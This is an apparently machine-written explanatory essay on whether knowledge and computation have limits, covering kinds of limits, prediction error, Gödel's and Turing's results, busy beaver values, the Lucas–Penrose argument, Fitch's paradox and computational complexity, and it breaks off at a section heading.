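# Whether knowledge and capability have limits, and which of those limits are only human

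## What would it mean for knowledge or capability to have a limit?

A limit on knowledge or capability is a point that a reasoner does not get past. A reasoner here is anything that works out answers, such as a person, a scientific community or a computer program. Philosophers, mathematicians and scientists have long disagreed about whether such limits exist and how near they are. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but a good part comes from the word "limit", which covers several different obstacles. An unsolved problem may have no solution, or it may have one that human brains are poorly suited to finding, or one that takes more time or evidence than anyone has yet had. These cases look alike from outside because in each one people try and fail.

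### Four kinds of limit

A *limit of the domain* is a bound that the subject matter sets for every possible reasoner. In noughts and crosses, two players who make no mistakes always draw. A child can learn to play without mistakes, and even the most powerful computer imaginable cannot beat a child who plays that way.

A *limit of the reasoner* comes from how a particular mind or machine is built, and a different mind or machine might not have it. For example, most people cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads. The school method takes a hundred single-digit multiplications and running totals of up to twenty digits, and people lose track. A cheap computer can multiply the numbers in far less than a second, so nothing in arithmetic itself prevents it.

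A *resource limit* depends on the time, energy, memory or money available, and it rises when these grow. For example, trying every possible divisor in turn is certain to find the prime factors of a 600-digit number eventually, but it may take about 10³⁰⁰ divisions (a 1 followed by 300 zeros). A machine that did a billion billion divisions a second would need some 10²⁸² seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Cleverer methods need far fewer steps, so a resource limit always applies to a particular method.

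An *information limit* depends on what has been observed, and thinking cannot remove it without new data. Any reasoner who knows only that a coin is fair will guess its tosses correctly half the time in the long run. Looking at the coin after it lands removes the limit.

The boundaries between these limits are not always clear. With pencil and paper, the person multiplying the ten-digit numbers would find the task tedious but possible. Whether the paper changes the reasoner or only the resources is a matter of convention. The usual convention counts memory inside the head as part of the reasoner and paper as a resource, but a different one would move "the human limit". The coin is similarly ambiguous. The guesser faces only an information limit if a good enough measurement of the coin's spin and speed would settle how it lands, but if no possible measurement would settle it, the limit belongs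 to the domain as well.

### Could knowledge run out?

There are infinitely many truths, because 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3, 3 + 1 = 4, and so on without end. So if a limit to knowledge means that there are only finitely many truths to know, there is no such limit. But a civilisation that only extended this list would not be making scientific progress.

It is much harder to say whether there are finitely many truths *worth knowing*, because the answer depends on how worth is measured, and nobody has agreed on a measure. Even if the fundamental laws of physics fit on a page, a description of everything one can build with them would not fit in a library. In *Mathematical Problems* (1900), David Hilbert, the leading German mathematician of the time, called the supply of mathematical problems "inexhaustible", since each solution brings numerous new ones. He was stating an expectation based on long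 experience and had not proved it.

A given task can have a ceiling on performance whatever the answer to the other two questions. For example, noughts and crosses can be played on a four-by-four board, then five-by-five, and so on, with a full line needed to win. A game on a board with *n* rows lasts at most *n*² moves, so in principle one could work backwards from every final position and find the best move at each step. Every board therefore has perfect play, which no reasoner can improve on. There is no largest board, so the domain is infinite even though every task in it has a ceiling.

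Hilbert believed both that mathematics will never run out of problems and that each definite problem can be settled. A field can still have more to discover after someone gets a perfect score on one test. Nor does an endless supply of truths mean that performance on any given task can improve forever. Some tasks, such as computing as many digits of π as possible, do have no maximum score, although any fixed amount of time and memory imposes one.

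### Dividing up a shortfall

When a person falls short of a perfect score, part of the gap may be the person's own doing, part may come from thin data or short time, and part may be beyond anyone. Write *H* for the human score, *B* for the best score that any reasoner could reach with the same data and resources, *B*⁺ for the best that any reasoner could reach with all the data and resources it could use, and *P* for perfection. Then

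$$P - H = (B - H) + (B^{+} - B) + (P - B^{+})$$

The first bracket is the improvement from better reasoning, the second is the improvement from more data and resources, and the third is the shortfall that nothing can remove. The first two add up to *headroom*, the distance between present performance and the best the domain allows.

Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of bent coin that look identical. One kind lands heads 80% of the time, and the other lands tails 80% of the time. Someone draws a coin, sees it tossed once, and must guess the next toss. Guessing at random is right 50% of the time. The best strategy is to guess that the first result will repeat, which is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Someone who had watched thousands of tosses of the coin would know which kind it was and would be right 80% of the time. The random guesser therefore falls 50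 percentage points short of perfect accuracy, with 18 points due to poor reasoning, 12 to scarce data and 20 to chance.

Outside toy cases nobody knows all four numbers, but statisticians have a formula that goes part of the way. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, apply it to forecasts about people's lives. Let *X* stand for everything recorded about a person, *Y* for the outcome, and *f*(*X*) for the prediction. The average squared error is then

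$$E\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + E\big[(E(Y \mid X) - f(X))^2\big]$$

The first term on the right is the *irreducible error*, which measures how much outcomes differ among people with identical records. Any predictor has to give those people the same forecast, so even the best possible one cannot remove this error. The second term is the *learning error*, the squared distance between the forecast and the true average outcome for people with that record. The formula holds whether a human expert or a machine makes the forecast.

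Hundreds of researchers entered a contest to predict the school grades of American 15-year-olds. They had 12,942 pieces of information about each child, gathered between birth and age nine, and the known grades of 2,121 children to learn from. On a scale where 0 is the score for predicting the average for everyone and 1 is perfect prediction, the best entry scored 0.19. To find out why the predictions were so poor, Lundberg and colleagues held 114 interviews in 40 of the families. One boy, whom they call Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 and an actual one of 1.75. During the term that counted, he had been attending his online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother put a stop to it and his grades recovered. All of this happened after age nine, so the contestants' data could not have included it.

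The interviews did not reveal a short list of missing survey questions that would have greatly improved the forecasts. This suggests that much of the error was irreducible given those records. However, the team had deliberately chosen many families whose children the best algorithm predicted badly, so the sample cannot show how much of the error was of each kind. The learning error falls into two of the brackets above, because it could be reduced either by a better reasoner with the same 2,121 examples or by an ordinary reasoner with many more.

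Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object that error is "irreducible" only relative to the information at hand. For example, a survey at age fifteen could have asked Charles where he did his schoolwork. They divide the error more finely, into faults of the model, faults in measuring the outcome, faults in measuring or choosing the features, and inherent randomness. Better modelling and measurement can remove everything except the randomness, but they add that nobody can tell when only randomness is left, because nobody knows what data people will one day be able to collect. If they are right, researchers can often estimate the first bracket and sometimes the second, while the third is whatever error remains when people stop finding improvements.

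A large error is therefore poor evidence that a theory has much room to improve. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) compares theories of human behaviour with the best prediction achievable from the same features. With plentiful data, a table of the average outcome for each combination of features gives an estimate of that best prediction. Cumulative prospect theory, a standard theory of how people value gambles, captured 95% of the predictable variation, although its mean squared error was 67.38. The best model of how people make up "random" sequences captured only 24%. So the theory of gambles can improve little without new features, while the model of random sequences could improve a great deal using the features it already has.

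### Evidence for telling the limits apart

Only a proof of impossibility can show that a limit applies to every reasoner, including those nobody has met yet. For centuries people tried to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. They also looked for a formula that solves every equation of the fifth degree using only arithmetic and roots. Hilbert counts both among the old problems that mathematicians finally settled, "although in another sense than that originally intended", by proving that no solution exists. Such a proof covers only the task as stated, so a computer can still calculate the solutions of a fifth-degree equation to any number of decimal places.

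Proofs about the physical world are weaker. In *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, an essay on whether physics has reached its limits, the physicist Hossenfelder (2010) points out that a proof is only as good as its assumptions, and that nobody can verify that a mathematical description fits the world exactly. For example, the Coleman–Mandula theorem restricts how the symmetries of particle physics can combine, but physicists found a loophole in its assumptions that led to the large field of supersymmetry. Hossenfelder concludes that nobody can ever identify a fundamental impossibility in physics with certainty. That seems right, but observation can still give us strong grounds for thinking something is impossible, as it does for perpetual motion.

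A second kind of evidence is performance that has reached a proven bound. Suppose someone must put five cards in order by asking only which of two cards is higher. The cards have 120 possible orders, but six answers can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 of them, so six questions cannot always be enough. A known method never needs more than seven, so no future intelligence can improve on that worst case.

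When performance falls short of the bound, it is less clear whether improvement is possible, because the bound may be looser than the true limit. The same counting argument shows that sorting twelve cards takes at least 29 questions. The best known method takes 30, and an exhaustive computer search showed that no method can do it in 29, so the known method was already the best possible.

If a second reasoner does better than the first even once, the first had not reached a limit of the domain. That success doesn't show how much further anyone could go. It also doesn't prove that the first reasoner's brain was at fault, since the second may have had more data or more time. To establish that, the two must work from the same evidence with comparable resources. If the second reasoner also fails, we learn much less, because the two may share a weakness, particularly if one learned from the other.

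If performance improves after someone adds data or resources, a lack of data or resources had been holding it back. The classic case comes from the French philosopher Auguste Comte. In an 1835 passage that the American Institute of Physics reprints in *Comte's Bad Prediction*, he wrote that people would never by any means be able to study the chemical composition of the stars. He assumed that all knowledge of stars must come down to simple visual observation. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that the spectrum of a body's light reveals which substances the body contains. Comte had mistaken an information limit for a limit of the domain, since starlight already carried the information he thought people could never get.

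A plateau in performance is harder to interpret than a rise. Yan and Rahal expect predictions to improve as relevant information accumulates, but not always smoothly, so a plateau may come before a jump.

Repeated failure by people is missing from this list because it fits all four kinds of limit equally well. People failed for generations to square the circle and to learn what stars are made of. The first failure came from the domain and the second from a missing instrument, but an observer could not have told which was which from the record of failure alone. Hossenfelder makes the same point about the decades without a breakthrough in fundamental physics, arguing that a long wait shows that progress has not yet been possible, not that it never will be. Failure is some evidence of a limit when many capable people have thoroughly searched a well-defined space, though even then it mostly shows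 how far those people could reach.

### "We shall not know"

The modern dispute goes back to *Ignoramus et ignorabimus* ("we do not know and we shall not know"), an 1872 speech by the Berlin physiologist du Bois-Reymond to the Society of German Natural Scientists and Physicians. He borrowed an imaginary mind from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, one that knows every force and the position of every particle and can calculate the whole past and future from them. Du Bois-Reymond argued that even this mind would not understand what matter and force ultimately are, or how consciousness arises. If we knew the position and motion of every atom in a brain, he said, we could predict its reflexes and say which atomic movements accompany a toothache, but no imaginable motion would explain why anything should hurt. He thought a mind that rebuilt Julius Caesar atom by atom would restore Caesar's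 memories and ambitions and still not understand how the atoms produced them.

In 1880 he extended the list to seven riddles and said three of them could never be solved: the nature of matter and force, the origin of motion, and the origin of simple sensations.

This claim is about a limit of the domain, since it is meant to hold even with perfect information and unlimited calculation. Du Bois-Reymond supports it partly with an argument about the form of the explanation, that more facts about motion only ever yield further facts about motion. But he also relies heavily on what is "inconceivable", and what a person cannot conceive is first of all evidence about that person. That inability would fit equally well with *cognitive closure*, the state of a mind that cannot form the concepts an answer needs, or with an idea that nobody has had yet.

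Hilbert answered du Bois-Reymond twice. In his 1900 lecture he declared that there is no *ignorabimus* in mathematics, and that every definite problem must end either in an answer or in a proof that it cannot be solved. He admitted that nobody had proved this conviction. *David Hilbert's Radio Address* (Smith 2014) recounts how, thirty years later, he spoke in his home city of Königsberg to the same society that du Bois-Reymond had addressed, and rejected the *ignorabimus* for natural science as well. He closed with the words "We must know, we will know." He drew on Comte's mistake about the stars and, according to *Comte and Hilbert*, claimed that Comte had failed to find an unsolvable problem because none exists. That inference is weak, since one bad example of an unsolvable problem does not show that there are no good ones. The day before the speech, at a round table in the same city,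 the logician Kurt Gödel had announced the first of his incompleteness theorems, which ruled out Hilbert's plan for securing the foundations of mathematics.

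## Can everything true be proved or computed?

Hilbert had hoped for a fixed list of axioms and rules that would settle every mathematical question, and for a mechanical method of finding the answers. Gödel proved the first impossible in 1931, and the English mathematician Alan Turing proved the second impossible in 1936. Turing's argument is easier to understand, and Gödel's theorem follows from it in a few lines.

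### The halting problem

Turing started from a simple model of a person calculating by following rules. A *Turing machine* has an endless tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed table lists what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Some entries stop the machine. Despite this simplicity, some Turing machines have *universality*, which means that with enough time they can run any program that any other computer can run.

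Gödel, Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church each proposed a definition of what a mechanical procedure can compute, and the definitions turned out to be equivalent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains. Most logicians therefore accept the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can compute anything a person can work out by following rules. Nobody can strictly prove the thesis, because "following rules" is an informal idea.

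Some programs finish and others run forever. For example, a program could check 4, 6, 8 and so on, stopping at the first even number that is not the sum of two primes. It would halt only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. A general method for telling which programs halt would therefore settle this conjecture and many others without any new ideas from mathematicians.

Suppose such a method existed as a program *H* that takes the text of any program and any input, and always correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever".

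1. Since a program is a piece of text, it can serve as an input, even to itself. Write a new program *D* that takes the text of a program *P* and uses *H* to find out whether *P* halts when its input is its own text.
2. If *H* outputs "halts", *D* goes into an endless loop. If *H* outputs "runs forever", *D* stops.
3. Now run *D* on its own text. If *H* outputs "halts" for this case, *D* loops forever. If *H* outputs "runs forever", *D* stops. *H* is wrong either way.

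So *H* cannot exist. Time and memory play no part in the argument, which makes this a limit of the domain for every reasoner that works by rules. A program that learns or rewrites itself is still a program, and the proof covers it too. (The cost of computations that do finish is a separate matter.)

If a program halts, anyone can confirm it by running the program and waiting, so a computer could list all the halting programs. But no computer could list all the programs that run forever, because watching both lists until a given program appeared would then solve the halting problem. For any single program, either a machine that always prints "halts" or one that always prints "runs forever" gives the right answer, but no one method works for all programs.

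### From halting to incompleteness

A *formal system* consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough that a computer can check whether a text is a valid proof. The system is *consistent* if it never yields both a statement and its negation. Statements about programs can be expressed in arithmetic, because one can code each step of a program's run as a whole number and use addition and multiplication to describe how each step leads to the next.

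Let *F* be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic and yields no false statements about programs. If *F* contained a proof or a disproof of every statement of the form "program *P* halts", a computer could solve the halting problem. It would go through all possible texts in order of length, check whether each is a proof in *F*, and stop when it found a proof or disproof that *P* halts. Turing proved that no computer can solve the halting problem, so there is at least one program that *F* can neither prove nor disprove halts. That program must run forever, because if it halted, a record of its run would be a proof in *F* that it does.

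bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* gives an example, a machine *M* that searches through the proofs of *F* and halts if it finds a proof that *M* never halts. If such a proof existed, *M* would find it and stop, and the record of the run would prove that *M* halts, so *F* would be inconsistent. So if *F* is consistent, *M* runs forever and *F* contains no proof that it does.

Gödel's second theorem, that no consistent system of this kind contains a proof of its own consistency, follows from a short extension of this argument. One can carry out the reasoning about *M* inside *F*, which gives a proof in *F* that if *F* is consistent, *M* never halts. If *F* also contained a proof that *F* is consistent, the two proofs together would give a proof in *F* that *M* never halts, and no such proof exists if *F* is consistent.

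The first theorem, as J. Barkley Rosser improved it in 1936, is that any consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statement neither provable nor refutable. Systems with less arithmetic can be complete, such as the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. The logician Alfred Tarski showed that elementary Euclidean geometry, which children learn at school, is also complete, as Hilbert had hoped.

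Gödel's theorem shows that every system leaves some truth unproved, but that truth can differ from system to system. Any truth is provable in some system, if only because one can add it as an axiom. Feferman (2006), in *Provenly Unprovable*, lists as a popular misconception the idea that the theorem means some truths can never be proved. Drawing that conclusion is the same mistake as inferring from "every person has a mother" that one woman is everybody's mother.

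Axioms added at random would prove falsehoods as easily as truths, so new ones need good reasons, which people can sometimes find. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, cannot prove its own consistency, but the axioms for sets of whole numbers can. Those axioms cannot prove their own consistency either, but a system one level higher can. In 1962 the American logician Solomon Feferman proved that a similar sequence of systems, continued past all the finite levels, can reach every truth of arithmetic. Each step adds the principle that everything provable so far is true. But only some ways of continuing the sequence work, and choosing a suitable one takes as much knowledge as the sequence was meant to provide.

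### Chaitin's theorem

In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin found a form of incompleteness that affects almost every string of 0s and 1s. The *complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, but a string recording a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

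Chaitin proved that for every consistent formal system *F* there is a number *L* such that *F* contains no proof that any particular string has complexity above *L*. To see why, write a program that goes through the proofs of *F* until it finds one showing that some string has complexity above *L*, and then prints that string. The program has to include the axioms and rules of *F*, a search routine and the number *L*, so its length in bits is about

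$$c + \log_2 L$$

where *c* depends only on *F*. The logarithm grows much more slowly than *L*, so for a large enough *L* the whole program is shorter than *L* bits. If it ever found a proof, it would print, from fewer than *L* bits, a string that supposedly needs more than *L*. So it never finds one.

Only finitely many programs have *L* bits or fewer, so *F* can prove the exact complexity of only finitely many strings. The smallest *L* for which this argument works is not much larger than the length of *F* itself. Someone who tosses a coin a million times can be practically certain that the result has high complexity, but cannot prove it from any axioms that fit on a few pages. A longer list of axioms can prove the complexity of more strings, unless the added axioms are redundant and yield no new theorems.

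### The busy beaver

The clearest example of where incompleteness begins is a function that the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with *n* states and two symbols takes before halting, counting only machines that start on a tape of zeros and eventually halt. For example, BB(2) is 6, because the longest-running two-state machine that halts does so at step six, after writing four 1s.

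Every BB(*n*) is a definite whole number, but no program can compute the function. Anyone who knew BB(*n*) could tell whether an *n*-state machine halts by running it for that many steps, since a machine still running after that will never stop. Any upper bound on BB(*n*) would work too, so BB(*n*) eventually outgrows every function that a computer can calculate.

The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) explains that proving a value requires finding a machine that halts after exactly that many steps and proving that every other machine of the same size either halts no later or runs forever. The fifth value took more than forty years longer than the fourth. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved that BB(5) = 47,176,870 in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. There are about 17 trillion five-state machines, but many differ only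 trivially, so the team had to decide whether 181,385,789 of them halt. They checked the result with Coq, a program that verifies proofs. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), by July 2026 others had translated the proof for a second checker, Lean, partly with the help of the AI model Claude.

The sixth value is of a different order. Write 10↑↑*k* for a tower of *k* tens, so that 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10¹⁰. In 2022 searchers found a six-state machine that runs for more than 10↑↑15 steps, a number that nobody could write out in digits even with Quanta Magazine's (2025) suggestion of carving one into every atom in the cosmos. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists the current record, which a contributor known as mxdys set in June 2025:

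$$BB(6) > 10\uparrow\uparrow(10\uparrow\uparrow(10\uparrow\uparrow 8.10))$$

You can picture it by building a tower of a little over eight tens, using the resulting number as the height of a second tower, and using that result as the height of a third.

At the end of October 2026, mxdys's list still had 1,303 six-state machines that nobody had shown either to halt or to run forever. Whether one of them, Antihydra, halts depends on a sequence that starts at 8. Each number is the previous one multiplied by 3/2 and rounded down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. Antihydra halts if, at any point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. The odd and even numbers look about as evenly mixed as coin tosses, so the machine almost certainly never halts, but no one has proved it. The problem resembles the Collatz problem, a famous unsolved question about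 a similar sequence.

AI systems have met the same obstacle. *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (iXBT, 2026) reports that a system built by researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge worked out and proved compact rules for the behaviour of 11 six-state machines that had no documented analysis. It is still unknown whether those machines halt. Humans and AI have both failed to settle the question, but this is only weak evidence that it can't be settled. The answers may be impossible to prove from the standard axioms, or they may only be hard to prove.

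Mathematicians have proved that the standard axioms of mathematics, if consistent, cannot establish how some larger machines behave. These axioms are Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, usually with the axiom of choice added, which makes no difference here. A machine can go through all the proofs in ZF and halt if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second theorem ZF cannot prove that it does. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built the first explicit machine whose behaviour the axioms cannot settle, with 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* traces how people then reduced the number of states to 432 by August 2025 and, with AI's help, to 215 on 21 October 2026.

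ZF therefore cannot prove the value of BB(215) either, assuming that its theorems about such machines are true. If it could prove that BB(215) is some number *b*, then a record of the 215-state machine's first *b* steps would complete a proof that the machine runs forever, and that proof would be finite, however long. The same holds for every larger size, so ZF can prove only finitely many busy beaver values. The first one it cannot prove lies somewhere from BB(6) to BB(215). A reader's comment on Scott Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* quotes Aaronson, a computer scientist who studies the function, as guessing that the standard axioms already fail to prove the value at seven, eight or nine states.

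The 215-state machine marks a limit of ZF, not of mathematicians. Most mathematicians are confident that ZF is consistent and therefore that the machine never halts, and anyone who adds the consistency of ZF as an axiom can prove that it never halts. But the stronger system cannot prove whether some larger machine halts, so working out busy beaver values indefinitely would require an endless supply of new axioms.

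### Is the mind a machine?

These results apply to reasoners that follow rules, but whether people are such reasoners is a separate question. In his 1951 Gibbs Lecture to the American Mathematical Society, Gödel concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are equations for which the mind can never determine whether whole-number solutions exist.

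*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner 2018) sets out the argument with three collections of arithmetical statements. *T* contains the true ones, *F* those that a particular machine can prove, and *K* those that an idealised human mind could prove given unlimited time and paper. If *K* contains only truths and is the same as *F* for some machine, then *F* is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem it misses some truth. *K* misses that truth too, and it doesn't contain the negation, which is false, so the question is absolutely undecidable for the human mind. The only way to avoid this is for no machine to match *K*, and even then some questions may be absolutely undecidable.

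This is about as exact as anyone has been about whether a limit is in us or in the subject itself. If Gödel's first alternative holds and the second fails, as he believed, the limits of formal proof apply to machines but not to human reasoning in arithmetic. If the second holds, some truths of arithmetic have no proof that people could conceive. A machine built on different axioms could still output one of those truths, but no human proof could confirm it.

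Gödel did not think he could prove the first alternative, but the British philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in 1989, thought they could. They argued as follows. Suppose someone presents a machine *F* and says that it matches my mathematical ability. By Gödel's theorem, *F* cannot prove its own consistency. But I can see that *F* is consistent, so I know something *F* cannot prove, and therefore I am not *F*. The same reply works for any machine, so I am not a machine.

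The weak step is "I can see that *F* is consistent". Koellner gives the example of Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom. That system is consistent only if the hypothesis is true, so seeing that it is consistent would require settling the hypothesis, which was still unsolved when Koellner wrote. The hypothesis is equivalent to a claim that some program never halts, and any other claim of that form would serve equally well. Lucas and Penrose would need to know every truth of that form to see whether each machine is consistent. No machine can have that knowledge, so crediting the mind with it assumes their conclusion.

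The argument does establish that if I know that *F* yields only truths, I am not *F*. But as Gödel pointed out, I could still be a machine whose correctness I cannot prove. Raatikainen lists Hilary Putnam, George Boolos, Martin Davis, Stewart Shapiro and Feferman among those who have found the argument flawed. Feferman thought a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he found no support for that opinion in Penrose's argument.

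Koellner writes down axioms for truth, machine provability and what an idealised mind can prove. The axioms concede a lot to Lucas and Penrose, including that this mind knows every logical truth, even those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. William Reinhardt had already proved Gödel's disjunction from these axioms, and had shown that the mind cannot know that any particular machine is its equal. But he found no contradiction in supposing that some machine does match the mind. Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that the mind could even know that such a machine exists, though not which one it is. In the same way, someone can know that one ticket in a lottery will win without knowing which.

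In 1994 Penrose offered a subtler argument, which supposes that I know I am *F* and tries to derive a contradiction. It needs notions of truth and provability that apply to statements about truth and provability, where paradoxes such as "this sentence is false" arise. Stern's *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* finds that no consistent theory captures the argument in a straightforward way. Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018) builds a consistent system with the notions the argument needs and shows that the argument is invalid in it. Gödel's disjunction is provable in that system, but neither half can be proved or refuted there.

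The idealisation may be the main problem. A real person writes down only finitely many theorems in a lifetime, and a machine with a long enough list could print exactly those. The dispute is therefore about a mind that has endless time and makes no mistakes, and it is unclear how such a mind would extend the abilities of real ones. Koellner is sceptical of the terms of the debate. Gödel's disjunction connects two possible limits, but logic alone has not settled which of them is real.

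### A truth that nobody could know

A short philosophical argument about knowledge of any kind, including knowledge from observation, challenges the view that every truth can be known. *Anti-realists* such as the British philosopher Michael Dummett have held versions of this view. They think it makes no sense to call a statement true if nobody could, even in principle, find out that it is.

Suppose a jar once held an even number of beans, and nobody ever counted them or otherwise learned that the number was even. Let *p* be "the number was even", and let *Kp* mean that somebody at some time knows *p*.

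1. It is true that *p* and not *Kp*: the number was even and nobody ever knows it.
2. If every truth can be known, somebody could know this one.
3. That person would know both parts. Knowing the first part means that *Kp* is true. Knowing the second means that *Kp* is false, because whatever a person knows is true.
4. This is a contradiction, so nobody could know the statement in step 1.

Anyone who thinks that all truths are knowable must accept the absurd conclusion that every truth is known. The American logician Frederic Fitch published the argument for this in 1963. He had learned it in 1945 from an anonymous referee, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) identifies as Alonzo Church.

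Timothy Williamson pointed out that anti-realists could reject the rule of classical logic that leads from "not not *p*" to *p*, as many of them do anyway. They then no longer have to accept that every truth is known, only that no truth is unknown, which is a weaker claim in their logic. But they still have to accept that if nobody ever knows *p*, then *p* is false. Since nobody counted the beans, it would follow that the number was not even and, by the same reasoning, that it was not odd.

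Dorothy Edgington suggests that a person in a different possible situation, where somebody did count, could know that in *our* situation the number was even and nobody knew. But it is unclear how that person could think about our situation in particular, having no contact with it. Neil Tennant restricts the principle to statements that one can know without contradiction, and Dummett restricts it to basic statements and builds up the rest from those. Critics call such restrictions ad hoc. Tennant answers that the interesting dispute was always about whether some subject matter is beyond us, and that Fitch's argument depends only on logical form.

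Tennant's answer seems right on the question of limits. Fitch's argument does give a limit that holds for every reasoner, but anybody could have counted the beans. The only thing nobody could have known is the combined statement that a fact is true and nobody knows it, because learning the fact would have made that statement false.

### Which questions are out of reach?

Hilbert called the supply of mathematical problems inexhaustible, but he had no proof. A proof follows from incompleteness, which shows more than that sums go on forever. The endless series 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3, and so on follows from the same few axioms, but no fixed set of axioms yields all of arithmetic. To keep going, mathematicians would always need new principles as well as new deductions.

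We can infer little from this about which of the questions people care about are out of reach. The clearest case is the continuum hypothesis, the first problem on Hilbert's list of 1900, which concerns whether there is a size of infinity between the number of whole numbers and the number of points on a line. Gödel showed in the late 1930s that the standard axioms cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it. Philosophers and mathematicians still disagree about whether better axioms could settle it or whether it has no definite answer. But mathematicians proved Fermat's Last Theorem, the four-colour theorem and Kepler's conjecture about stacking spheres without new axioms. Feferman, in *The impact of the incompleteness theorems on mathematics*, remarks that the actual importance of Gödel's results for mathematics is "little understood".

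Nothing about an open problem shows whether it is independent of the axioms or only difficult. For a conjecture like Goldbach's, a proof of independence would also show that the conjecture is true, because it would show that the axioms cannot refute it. If the conjecture were false, a finite calculation would expose a counterexample, and the axioms would be enough to refute it.

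## Which problems would take any computer too long?

No program can solve the halting problem, even with unlimited time. Many other problems have a method that always finishes but would take longer than the universe has existed. Such a problem is permanently out of reach only if no faster method exists, which is very hard to prove. In the autumn of 2026, AI models found a faster method for one famous problem, though most experts had expected none to exist, and proved several limits that people had only conjectured.

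### How the work grows

Computer scientists compare methods by how the number of steps grows with the size *n* of the problem. Sorting *n* numbers takes about *n* log₂ *n* steps. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices (square grids of numbers) takes about *n*³ steps by the school method, because each of the *n*² entries in the answer is a sum of *n* products.

*3-SAT* is the problem of deciding whether *n* on–off switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names up to three switches and a position for each, such as "switch 1 on, switch 4 off or switch 7 on", and is satisfied if at least one of those switches is in its named position. Trying the settings one by one takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Before October 2026, the fastest known method, which makes some random choices, took about 1.307ⁿ steps.

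At a billion steps a second, and ignoring smaller factors, these methods take the following times.

| *n* | Sorting | Matrix multiplication, school method | 3-SAT, trying everything | 3-SAT, best method before October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09 microseconds | 8 microseconds | 1 millisecond | 0.2 microseconds |
| 50 | 0.3 microseconds | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days | 0.7 milliseconds |
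| 100 | 0.7 microseconds | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years | 7 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10 microseconds | 1 second | about 10²⁸⁴ years | about 10¹⁰⁰ years |

A computer a thousand times faster could sort a list hundreds of times as long, or multiply matrices ten times as wide, in the same time. But if it solved 3-SAT by trying every combination of true and false values, it could handle only about ten more variables.

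A method runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that some program solves in polynomial time. Ordinary computers can imitate one another with only a polynomial loss of speed, so a problem that is in P for one of them is in P for all. (Quantum computers may be an exception for a few problems, such as finding prime factors.)

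The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems where a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. 3-SAT is in NP because a computer can quickly check a proposed setting against the rules. Every problem in P is also in NP. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook, Richard Karp and Leonid Levin discovered that some problems in NP, including 3-SAT, are *NP-complete*, which means that a polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP problem, which is still open. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) reports that most researchers suspect the answer is no.

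### Problems that provably need exponential time

Some problems are certainly outside P. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved this in 1965 with the *time hierarchy theorem*, which adds a time limit to the argument about halting. One such problem is to decide whether a program *P*, given its own text of *n* symbols as input, outputs "yes" within 2ⁿ steps. Running *P* for that long always gives the answer. If a program *F* always gave the right answer in only 2^(n/2) steps, one could write a program *D*, as in the halting proof, that runs *F* on any program's text and outputs the opposite answer. *D* would need barely more steps than *F*, so on its own text it would finish well within 2ⁿ steps. (If the text is too short for this, unused lines can be added.) *F*'s answer about *D* would therefore be wrong, so *F* cannot exist. The same argument rules out every polynomial-time method, so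 this is a limit of the domain.

The question about *D* is artificial, but some natural problems are just as hard. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time needed to work out who wins from a given chess position grows exponentially with the size of the board, if one drops the rule that ends a game after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Their theorem does not apply to ordinary chess, which has a single board size.

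### Why a worst-case bound may not matter

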